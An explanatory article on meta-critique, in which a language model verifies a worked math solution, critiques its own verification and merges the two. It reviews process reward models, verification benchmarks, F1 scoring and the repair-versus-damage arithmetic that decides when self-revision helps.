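# Meta-critique: language models that critique and revise their own verifications

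## How language models verify solutions step by step

In meta-critique, a language model checks a worked solution, criticises its own check, and merges the two into a revised judgment. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used this procedure in *ScalePRM* to produce training data for models that grade mathematical reasoning. Meta-critique is part of automatic verification, in which language models judge solutions that language models wrote. The field has grown because models now produce long solutions and proofs faster than people can read them, and anyone who trains or uses such a model needs to know which solutions are correct. Nearly all the direct evidence on meta-critique comes from mathematics.

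### What a verifier reads and writes

A verifier is a language model that judges whether a solution is correct. It receives the problem and a solution divided into numbered steps, usually without a reference answer. Its output, called a verification, contains an analysis of each step and a label of correct or incorrect, followed by a verdict on whether the whole solution is correct. Some researchers ask only for the number of the first wrong step, which also determines the verdict.

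The verdict should agree with the step labels, since one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong, but a language model may not keep them consistent. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) therefore gave zero reward in training to any verification whose verdict contradicted its step labels.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of step-by-step verification. A small open model was asked to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Its solution subtracts 360° and correctly gets cos 208°, but then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which turns 208° into −28° and leads towards an answer of 28. The identity lacks a minus sign, and the right answer is 152. Another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, acted as verifier. It accepted the first two steps, then tested the identity with θ = 30°. Since cos 150° = −√3/2 and cos 30° = √3/2,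 the identity fails, and the verifier identified the third step as the first error.

### Right answers, wrong steps

Grading a solution by its final answer alone takes less work than checking each step. This works when someone already knows the answer, but it misses wrong steps that still lead to the right answer. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Two errors can also cancel out, or a solver can correctly guess a general formula from three small cases.

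Solutions with a correct final answer but an error in the steps are common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts read model-written solutions with correct final answers and counted how many contained an error. The share was 3.5% on grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models of 2024 and before, so the exact rates do not carry over to today's models, but the share rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions. Proofs are harder still to check, because they have no final answer to compare and their correctness depends entirely on their steps.

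A process reward model (PRM) is trained to judge each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the solution as a whole. A PRM can be used to pick the best of several solutions or to provide a reward while training another model. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, compared the two kinds of model. Its PRM estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these into a score for the solution, so ten steps at 95% each would give about 60%. When choosing among many sampled solutions per problem, the PRM selected one with a correct final answer for 78.2% of a set of MATH problems, more than either the outcome model or a majority vote over answers. The two large models had different training data, but the PRM also did better in a controlled comparison of smaller models.

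Early process reward models returned only a score for each step. Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, call such models discriminative and distinguish them from generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before they judge. Only generative verifiers produce written reasoning that a second model call could critique.

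Training a PRM requires step labels, which people are slow to produce. PRM800K, released by Lightman and colleagues, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 67 labels per problem. Labellers could mark each step positive, negative or neutral, and the supervision ran only as far as the first wrong step. Harder mathematics takes more labour. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of olympiad-level solutions, reports over 500 hours of human labour for 1,860 steps, or about sixteen minutes per step including review.

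Several groups have looked for ways to label steps without human annotators. One popular method samples many continuations from a given step and counts how often they reach the known answer. Zheng and colleagues object that these labels depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations, and that a continuation can reach the right answer after a wrong step, which corrupts the label. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model write each proof step in both prose and the formal language Lean, then used the Lean checker to label the step. They obtained 152,000 step labels this way.

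Rahman and colleagues instead had a language model verify each solution, used extra computation to improve the verifications, and trained PRMs on the results. Meta-critique was one of their methods for improving the verifications. A score reported for meta-critique can therefore measure the performance of a PRM trained on the revised verifications rather than the accuracy of the revised verdicts.

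### Missed errors, false alarms and F1

A verifier can make a missed error, labeling a wrong step correct, or a false alarm, labeling a sound step incorrect. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from the model Qwen3-8B. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the verifier repeated the step without redoing the arithmetic and accepted it. Another solution correctly described a rectangle of 4 by 5 yards, but the verifier rejected the step over the question of which dimension counted as the length.

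A verifier may also correctly reject a flawed solution but point to the wrong step. It has raised a false alarm if that step comes before the real error, and missed the error if the step comes after it. Either way, the solution's author would try to fix the wrong step.

The usual summary score in this literature is F1, the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions (f) and its accuracy on correct ones (c):

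F1 = 2fc / (f + c)

Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 combines precision and recall, so Pandit and colleagues call this version "Balanced F1". A verifier with 50% accuracy on flawed solutions and 90% on correct ones scores 2 × 50 × 90 / 140 = 64.3. A verifier that passes everything has 0% accuracy on flawed solutions and 100% on correct ones, so it scores 0, although the ordinary mean of its two accuracies is 50. On the task of finding the first error in Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B had a mean of 49.4 and an F1 of 2.5. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers generally show the same pattern, marking nearly every step correct.

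Because the harmonic mean rewards balance, a verifier's F1 can rise while its overall accuracy falls, depending on the mix of correct and incorrect solutions it judges. Suppose the verifier with 50% accuracy on incorrect solutions and 90% on correct ones becomes stricter and moves to 60% and 80%. Its F1 rises from 64.3 to 68.6, while the arithmetic mean stays at 70. If nine in ten solutions are correct, its overall accuracy falls from 86% to 78%.

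Such shifts are easy to produce. Zhou and colleagues made a verifier harsher or more lenient by altering its internal activations, with no further training. The harsher verifier caught more errors but also rejected more sound solutions. A revision procedure can therefore raise F1 just by making the verifier harsher, so readers need its accuracy on both flawed and sound solutions to tell whether its judgment improved.

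### ProcessBench and Hard2Verify

Most of the results on step-by-step verification come from two benchmarks. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The verifier must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. It gets no credit for recognizing that a solution is flawed if it picks the wrong step. At least three experts with doctoral-level training read each solution, and up to two more read it if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded any solution on which no three of the five agreed, and they discarded about 30% of the solutions over the whole annotation process. Discarding these solutions makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes some of the hardest cases.

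For Hard2Verify, a smaller and harder benchmark, Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions to 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition. The solutions came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were frontier models in 2025. Experts labelled all 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong. The verifier's three tasks are to label every step, judge the whole solution, and find the first error. A step must also be properly supported, so a claim that one thing follows from another gets no credit unless the solution justifies it.

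The benchmarks differ in how they label steps that inherit an earlier error. For example, a solution might compute x = 2 when x should be 3, then correctly square 2 to get 4. Zheng and colleagues consider it debatable whether the second step is wrong, so ProcessBench has no labels after the first error. Pandit and colleagues count every step derived from a mistake as incorrect, as a strict contest marker would. In their own dataset, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mark every step after the first failure incorrect, whether or not it depends on the failure.

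This matters when comparing scores. A verification that flags x = 2 and then labels the squaring correct because the algebra is valid gets full marks on ProcessBench, but it misses an error in Hard2Verify's step-labelling task.

### How well current models do

Researchers still use scores from 2024 and 2025 as baselines. For example, Rahman and colleagues compare their PRMs with GPT-4o's F1 of 61.9 on ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured much newer models in October 2026. For Hard2Verify, they report balanced accuracy on whole solutions, which is the arithmetic mean of the accuracies on correct and incorrect solutions, not F1.

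| Model | ProcessBench, F1 | Hard2Verify, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 |

These scores are no higher than the best older results. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench in 2024, and GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7 when judging whole solutions on Hard2Verify in 2025. The studies used different prompts, so the comparison does not show that verifiers have got worse, but it does suggest that ProcessBench has little room left to separate strong models. Zheng and colleagues concede that some of its labels may be wrong, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues brought a 4-billion-parameter model to 83.0 by training it on PRM800K. Other recent small PRMs score lower. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.3 for a model of 4 billion parameters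 and 75.8 for one of 14 billion.

Verifiers still have much room for improvement on more advanced proofs. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, with expert judgments. They deliberately kept proofs on which a model's repeated verifications had disagreed, so the set is harder than a random sample. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, an F1 of 76.0. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones, an F1 of 54.4. When verifiers also had to give the right reasons, the best F1 of any model was 65.1. Missed errors therefore remain the larger problem on hard proofs, and a fair number of correct rejections come with faulty explanations.

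Research papers are even harder to check, at least for a smaller model. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each text and pooled everything the runs flagged. This caught around 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify, but missed roughly 40% of the known errors in 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake.

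Outside mathematics, there is little evidence and the scores are lower. On *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 61.1 on the inductive part, 60.6 on the mixed part and 35.2 on the deductive part.

### Spending more computation on a judgment

All of these scores except the pooled ones measure single-pass judging or something close to it, where the verifier writes one verification and nobody revises it. A verifier can use more computation at inference time in two basic ways. Parallel scaling combines independent attempts, for instance by taking a majority vote among sixteen verifications of the same solution. In sequential scaling, the model builds on what it wrote in earlier calls. Meta-critique is sequential because the model rereads its first verification in a second call and looks for missed errors, false alarms and bad reasoning.

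## The three steps: verify, critique, merge

Meta-critique takes three calls to a language model, one each for the verification, the critique and the merge. Rahman and colleagues used Qwen3-32B for all three calls and changed only the prompt.

With q for the problem and s for the solution, the calls are:

v_init = Verify(q, s)

κ = Critique(q, s, v_init)

v_final = Merge(q, s, v_init, κ)

Here v_init is the first verification, κ is the critique and v_final is the revised verification. Rahman and colleagues write the last call as Merge(v_init, κ), but their merge prompt also contains the problem and the solution. The model can therefore recheck a step when the verification and the critique disagree.

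### The first verification

In the first call, the model acts as a math verifier and grades student work step by step. A step with any error or omission is marked incorrect, with no partial credit. The verification ends with a fixed line that answers Yes or No to the question "Is the answer correct", so that a program can extract the verdict.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) contains an earlier prompt with nearly the same layout, in which the model plays a math teacher and finishes with the same question. That prompt also supplies the expected solution for comparison. Rahman and colleagues don't supply one, so their verifier has to work out for itself whether each step is correct.

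The closing question is slightly ambiguous. If a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, the literal answer to the question is Yes, but the verdict should be No.

The prompt includes two sample verifications, one of a correct solution and one of a flawed solution. The flawed solution is to a problem about how much Tim should invest now to have $60,000 in five years, if the bank pays 7% a year, compounded quarterly. The interest is 1.75% per quarter for 20 quarters, so he needs 60,000 / 1.0175²⁰. The first three steps set this up correctly, but step 4 gives 1.0175²⁰ as 1.419067 instead of 1.414778. Step 5 divides and gets 42,353.92, which step 6 rounds to $42,354. The correct answer is $42,409.

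The sample verification identifies the mistake and labels steps 4, 5 and 6 incorrect. Step 6 rounds correctly but starts from a wrong number, so labeling it incorrect follows the same strict convention as Hard2Verify.

### The critique

In the second call, the model has to decide whether the verification was right about each step. The prompt lists four common faults, which the compound-interest problem can illustrate:

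- **Missed errors.** The verification might accept 1.419067 in step 4.
- **False alarms.** The verification might reject step 2 because the formula uses 1.75% per quarter instead of 7%.
- **Wrong reasoning.** The label is right, but the explanation is mistaken or incomplete.
- **An inconsistent verdict.** The verification might label step 4 incorrect but still end with Yes because the method was sound.

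The sample verification has incomplete reasoning. It labels step 5 incorrect because the number carried over from step 4 is wrong, but it doesn't mention that the division is wrong too, since 60,000 / 1.419067 is about 42,281, not 42,354. A thorough critique would point this out, although no label would change. Such faults still matter because Rahman and colleagues train some of their PRMs on the written analyses as well as the labels.

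The model can critique a verification by checking the steps again with a different method and comparing the conclusions, or by looking for flaws in the verification itself. For step 4, checking again means computing 1.0175²⁰ another way. Looking for flaws might only reveal that the verification repeats 1.419067 without a supporting calculation, which would be a good reason to distrust the label but wouldn't show whether the number is wrong.

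The prompt also instructs the model to consider how it would verify each step "without referring to the original verification". But the original verification is in the same prompt, so it can still influence the new check. For example, if it contains a plausible but wrong argument for a step, the model reads that argument before writing its own.

The critique is mostly free text. The model reasons about each step and then judges whether the verification was right, but it does not have to produce new labels in a fixed format, which appear only in the merge. The wording of the critique and merge prompts closely follows *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), where the model critiques one step at a time.

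### The merge

The third call merges the verification and the critique into a single text. If the critique found errors in the verification, the model must correct them, give the right reasoning, change the step labels where necessary and make the verdict agree with the labels. If the critique confirmed the verification, the model keeps all the labels and the verdict, and only adds to the explanations.

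The prompt has no instructions for handling a wrong critique. The model could use the problem and the solution to reject a bad objection, but Rahman and colleagues do not ask it to. A mistaken critique can therefore change a correct label to an incorrect one.

The revised verification must have the same format as the first, with a heading and a label for each step, a final verdict and no extra commentary. The model must also write it as if "in one go", adding transitions and reflective phrases and avoiding terms such as "the original verification".

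The reason is probably that the revised verifications serve as training data for PRMs that judge a solution in a single pass. If the training examples referred to an earlier verification, a PRM might learn to refer to one even when none exists. An example written as one text shows the PRM how to question a step, check it and revise its judgment before giving a label.

The revised verification does not show which labels changed, so to find out whether the revision helped, a researcher has to keep the first verification and compare both with the correct labels. The comparison gives a repair rate, the share of initially wrong judgments that revision makes right, and a damage rate, the share of initially right judgments that it makes wrong.

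### Correcting a missed error

Suppose, for illustration, that the first verification of Tim's investment had missed the error in step 4, which the sample verification catches. The verifier accepts 1.0175²⁰ ≈ 1.419067, labels all six steps correct and ends with Yes. The value is only 0.3% too high, so the error would be easy to miss without redoing the calculation.

In the critique, the model recomputes the power by repeated squaring:

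1.0175² = 1.035306

1.0175⁴ = 1.035306² = 1.071859

1.0175⁸ = 1.071859² = 1.148882

1.0175¹⁶ = 1.148882² = 1.319929

1.0175²⁰ = 1.0175¹⁶ × 1.0175⁴ = 1.319929 × 1.071859 = 1.414778

The critique therefore reports a missed error in step 4 and notes that steps 5 and 6 depend on it. The merge changes the labels as follows:

| Step | What the solution does | First verification (invented) | Revised verification |
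|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the compound-interest formula | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Substitutes the values | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Solves for the investment | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Gives 1.0175²⁰ as 1.419067 | Correct | Incorrect |
| 5 | Divides and gets 42,353.92 | Correct | Incorrect |
| 6 | Rounds to $42,354 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Verdict | | Yes | No |

The analysis of step 4 would now read as one train of thought. The verifier checks 1.419067 by squaring, gets 1.414778 and rejects the step. It then divides 60,000 by the corrected value and gives the answer as $42,409. The solution itself is unchanged and still ends with $42,354.

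The new label on step 4 would affect the score on both ProcessBench and the step-labelling task of Hard2Verify, but the new labels on steps 5 and 6 would affect only the Hard2Verify score.

### Revising solutions, sampling again and debate

In most work on self-correction, a model revises its solution. In Tim's case, the solver would rewrite the last three steps and answer $42,409. Meta-critique revises only the judgment about the solution. This matters when the solution is already correct, because the verifier can then do harm by rejecting a solution it had rightly accepted.

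In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 critiqued and revised its first answer, or solved the problem again, when it thought the answer might be wrong. Its accuracy on 1,859 questions from three benchmarks rose from 48.3% to 52.4%, at about one and a half times the cost. Because this gain is in correct answers, it is at best indirect evidence that a model can improve its verdicts in the same way.

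Another option is to sample a new verification with the first prompt. The model does not see the old verification, so it cannot copy a mistake from it. But if one verification accepts step 4 and the other rejects it, a majority vote needs more samples to break the tie, and the majority may be wrong. With meta-critique, the model also has the calculation by repeated squaring when it merges, which gives it a reason to prefer one label.

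*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) compares critique with majority voting in experiments with people. On mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, people who answered directly were right 66.3% of the time, those who critiqued answers 82.5%, and those who critiqued the critiques 90.6%. With comparable effort, a majority vote reached 81.8% over answers and 86.6% over critiques. Tallying the judgments from the earlier stages gave only 81.3%, so the last group of critics must have contributed something beyond those judgments. It is unclear whether this carries over to meta-critique, where one model writes both the verification and the critique and may miss the same errors both times.

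Meta-critique differs from debate, which gives different models opposing roles. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a proposer defends an answer, a critic responds and a judge decides whether the answer is correct. In meta-critique, no model has to defend the solution or the first verification, and the merge combines two texts by the same model instead of choosing between two sides.

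The debate experiments raise a concern about the merge. One judge, gpt-oss, did its own checking when it could not rely on agreement between the participants. When it had opening statements from both the proposer and the critic, it relied on their claims instead, even in cases where its verdict was correct. This behaviour depends on the model, since a Qwen3.5 judge worked through the problem itself for essentially every correct verdict. The merge also starts with two existing opinions, and a model could combine them without checking either. This is a guess, because the experiments did not include a merge.

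### Early work on self-critique

The parts of meta-critique existed before the procedure that combines them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques, mainly of summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique corrected the setting to a video game, and the revised summary mentioned Minecraft.

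Saunders and colleagues trained models on several separate tasks: deciding whether an answer had flaws, writing a critique, judging whether a critique was valid and helpful, and rewriting an answer in response to a critique. Meta-critique uses similar skills, but the model applies the last two to a verification, judging it in the second call and rewriting it in the third.

The critiques were mainly meant to help people. When people looked for flaws in deliberately misleading summaries, they found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them.

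Saunders and colleagues also tested whether models improved their own summaries more when they rewrote them with a critique than without one. Larger models improved their summaries either way, while small models barely improved them. Rewriting with a critique worked better only when the model sampled several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Even then, sampling several rewrites without critiques and choosing the best appeared to work at least as well for the same amount of computation.

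In meta-critique, a revised verification might be better because of the critique, or just because the model had another chance to write it. Rahman and colleagues compare meta-critique with single-pass judging and with voting, but not with a rewrite done without the critique, so their comparisons cannot separate these two explanations.

The three-call structure appeared in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). One model writes an answer, gives feedback on it and refines it, using a different prompt for each call and no extra training. The feedback and refinement can repeat up to four times, and the model sees its earlier attempts and feedback each time. Meta-critique makes the three calls only once and always merges, even if the critique found nothing wrong.

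Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. The early rounds of refinement helped most. On code optimisation, the first round raised the score from 22.0 to 27.0, and two more rounds raised it only to 28.8.

Specific feedback also worked better than generic feedback. When ChatGPT rewrote a text with the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The difference was much smaller on code optimisation, where the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. These results somewhat support the step-by-step critique in meta-critique, which should identify exactly what to change in the merge step.

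Mathematics was the exception, with accuracy unchanged for GPT-3.5 and only 0.2 points higher for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the feedback, because ChatGPT responded that everything looked good in 94% of cases. The gains exceeded 5 points when the model had an outside source to indicate whether its answer was wrong. These models are now old, but meta-critique has no outside source, so the merge step can still correct a mistake only if the critique finds it.

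The name "meta-critique" is also older than the procedure. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) introduced MetaCritique, a method that grades critiques but does not revise a verdict. It breaks a critique into small pieces of information and scores it for precision and recall. A critique loses precision when it makes false claims and recall when it leaves out real problems.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code, and its false claims were a central problem. To get training examples with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT.

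CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. A critique with more claims was more likely to include both a real bug and an invented one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between real and invented bugs by sampling 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and giving more or less weight to length when they chose one. They did not know which balance would be best for training other models.

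Human reviewers could also filter the claims. Some contractors started from a CriticGPT critique and could keep, edit or delete its comments, and they often deleted some. Together, the contractors and the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. In meta-critique, no person reviews the critique before it is used in the merge.

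## When a second look can improve a verdict

Meta-critique can correct wrong verdicts or overturn right ones. Its overall effect on accuracy depends on how often it does each, how many of the first verdicts were right, and how well a model can judge an existing verification. Some researchers expect judging a verification to be easier than judging the solution itself, because checking something usually takes less skill than producing it.

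### The break-even condition

Let a be the share of first verdicts that are right, r the repair rate and d the damage rate. Revision repairs a fraction r of the wrong verdicts, which make up 1 − a of the total, and damages a fraction d of the right ones. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)r − ad

so revision helps only if

r / d > a / (1 − a)

If a model's initial accuracy is 76%, close to the step-level agreement that Rahman and colleagues measured for single-pass judging, then 760 of every 1,000 judgments are right and 240 are wrong. If revision makes 5% of the right ones wrong, it adds 38 errors, so it must correct more than 38 of the 240 wrong ones, or about 16%, to improve accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the same 5% adds 45 errors, and revision must correct more than 45% of the 100 wrong judgments.

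The table gives the repair rate at which revision breaks even.

| Initial accuracy | Damage rate 2% | Damage rate 5% | Damage rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 76% | 6% | 16% | 32% |
| 90% | 18% | 45% | 90% |
| 95% | 38% | 95% | Impossible |

In the last cell, revision would damage 95 of 950 right judgments, and repairing all 50 wrong ones would not make up for it.

Reitich (2026) notes in *Correction and Corruption* that the formula is exact accounting and requires no assumptions about how models behave. It holds for any set of items, as long as the same rule scores each item before and after revision. Applying it to meta-critique means comparing both the first and the revised verdict with the correct one.

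A verdict is either yes or no, so changing a wrong verdict always makes it right. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that on questions with four options, telling five models whether their first answers were right or wrong raised accuracy by only 1.1 to 7.4 points over ordinary self-reflection. A model that knew its answer was wrong could still pick another wrong option, whereas the same hint about a verdict would reveal the right one. The difficulty in meta-critique is therefore finding which verdicts are wrong. A model that changed verdicts at random would have equal repair and damage rates, so it would improve accuracy only if more than half of its first verdicts were wrong.

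Whether revision improves verdicts overall also depends on the share of solutions that are flawed. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 40% of flawed ones. Revision makes it stricter, and it now rejects 20% of the flawed solutions it had accepted, but also 5% of the correct ones it had accepted. Out of 1,000 solutions, half of them flawed, revision corrects 40 verdicts and makes about 24 wrong. If only 100 are flawed, it corrects 8 and makes about 43 wrong. A revision procedure that helps on a benchmark with many flawed solutions can therefore do harm where most solutions are correct.

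Reitich found a similar issue when using measured rates to predict results on new arithmetic problems. Predictions from overall rates could fail when the mix of problems changed, and using separate rates for each group of problems reduced the average error. For verifiers, it would make sense to measure the rates separately on flawed and correct solutions.

### Damage over many steps

A single false alarm makes the verifier reject a correct solution, so a low damage rate per step can become a high one per solution. Suppose revision gives each correct step a 2% chance of a false alarm. If the false alarms are independent, the verifier rejects 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% of correct solutions with ten steps and 33% of those with twenty. Solutions in Hard2Verify average about nine steps.

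In practice, false alarms probably cluster, since a verifier that misreads a problem may wrongly flag several steps for the same reason. With ten steps and a 2% false-alarm rate per step, the share of solutions rejected could range from 2%, if false alarms always affect every step of a solution, to 20%, if no solution has more than one.

In speech transcription, a small reduction in damage across the whole text can mean far fewer spoiled transcripts. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) describes models that corrected draft transcripts with or without the audio. When models corrected their own drafts without the audio, they introduced errors into 12.8% to 31.9% of the error-free drafts, depending on the dataset. One model changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". With the audio, the models introduced errors into only 1.0% to 2.6% of error-free drafts, although damage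 measured across the whole text fell by just 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points.

False alarms can also make a verifier look better on flawed solutions. Suppose a ten-step solution has one wrong step, which the verifier misses. If the verifier has a 2% chance of a false alarm on each of the nine sound steps, it still has a 17% chance of rejecting the solution. The verdict would be correct even though the verifier flagged a sound step. ProcessBench would give no credit for it, but a benchmark that scores only verdicts would.

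### Measured repair and damage rates

Most published repair and damage rates are for models that revise their answers to questions. They show how the arithmetic works in practice, but they are only indirect evidence about revised verdicts.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the largest set of comparisons, covering 29 open-weight models on up to three benchmarks each. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. The results were worst on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, where revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models. BoolQ resembles verification in having two possible answers, but it tests reading comprehension, not mathematics.

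Two of Zhang's results show how much initial accuracy matters. Both models repaired 35.0% of their wrong answers:

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Repair rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Damage rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Repair rate needed to break even | 4.0% | 45.6% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The smaller model changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had few right answers to begin with. The larger model did this at a much lower rate but still ended up slightly worse.

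The gain of 25.5 points may overstate how much the reasoning improved, because 17.4% is a very low score for that model on grade-school problems. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates gains in content from gains in format, since a revision can raise a score just by putting the answer in a form the grading program can read. The same could happen with verifications if the first lacks a readable verdict and the revision has one.

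*MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science benchmark, shows how initial accuracy affects self-correction within one set of experiments. Across five models, self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. Models initially got more of the easy questions right, so there were fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that revision could make wrong.

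Newer models do somewhat better. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had models answer, critique and revise in three calls on the reasoning benchmark BBEH. On its multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3 Pro started at 84.0% accuracy. It corrected 25% of its wrong answers, more than the 18% needed to offset the 3.5% of right answers it made wrong. But accuracy rose by only about one point, which was not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 35.0%, where breaking even is much easier, but it corrected 20% of its wrong answers and made 38% of its right ones wrong, so its accuracy fell by half a point.

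The results were much better when answers were easy to check. On SAT problems, a model has to find true or false values that satisfy a logical formula, which can be hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 75.6% correctly, then fixed nearly three quarters of its wrong answers and made none of its right answers wrong. Across the tasks in BBEH, Stav and colleagues also found larger gains on tasks that two language models had rated easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. If this applies to verifications, a second look should help more with a calculation such as 1.0175²⁰ than with a dispute over whether a proof has justified a claim.

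A second possible difficulty is that stronger models' remaining errors are "deeper" and harder to correct than those of weaker models, as *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes. If so, the repair rate would fall as accuracy rises, even though more accurate models need a higher repair rate to benefit from revision. Gemini's small gains fit this idea, but they could also be small because it had little room to improve.

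### What changes the rates

Models need enough room to reason when they reconsider. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged models' answers to multiple-choice questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before answering again. A token, the unit in which the limits are set, is a word or part of a word. For Qwen3-4B on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the results were:

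| | Up to 96 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Damage rate | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.3 points | +5.7 points |

The longer replies raised both rates, but raised the repair rate much more. This favours meta-critique, where the model writes a critique of every step before revising the labels. However, Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and a user's challenge puts a kind of pressure on a model that the critique prompt does not.

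Reducing damage without also reducing repair is difficult. Lee altered the internal activations of Qwen3-4B and had it answer without reasoning. The strongest effect made the model less likely to change its answers at all. The damage rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but the repair rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change.

The text a model reads before revising also affects the result. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading Mistral's solution to each. Llama repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but damaged 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and damaged only 10 of its 173 right ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. Repair and damage rates therefore depend on the whole procedure, including the model, the prompt, the problems and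 the text the model reads. Rates for Qwen3-32B with one critique prompt may not hold for another model or prompt.

Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to work out the repair and damage rates. Reitich illustrates this with an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 grade-school problems at first and 183 after self-correction. It could have damaged eight right answers and repaired none, or damaged 17 and repaired all nine wrong ones. The totals fit any repair rate from zero to 100%. In another version of the experiment, the model revised only answers already known to be wrong, and the number of correct answers rose to 195. It could not damage any right answers in that version, so it must have repaired four of the nine wrong ones.

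### Repeated and selective revision

A model can revise more than once. If a is the accuracy before a round of revision, the accuracy after it is

(1 − d)a + r(1 − a)

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies this formula to each question over many rounds, assuming that the model sees only its latest answer and that the rates stay the same. Under these assumptions, accuracy moves towards r / (r + d). For example, with a repair rate (r) of 40% and a damage rate (d) of 5%, the limit is 89%. A model that starts at 76% rises to 82%, 85% and 87% over three rounds, while one that starts at 95% falls to 92% and then 91%.

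The limit is also the break-even accuracy, since revision helps models that start below it and harms those that start above it. Lee calculated it for two models that answered science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark with long replies. Qwen3-4B started at 85.9%, below its break-even accuracy of 93.2%, and gained 3.9 points. OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6%, above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%, and lost 1.2 points, although this loss was within the margin of error.

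Repeated revision may stop helping sooner than the formula suggests. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested up to five passes and found that almost all the new information came from the first revision. This somewhat supports using a single round in meta-critique.

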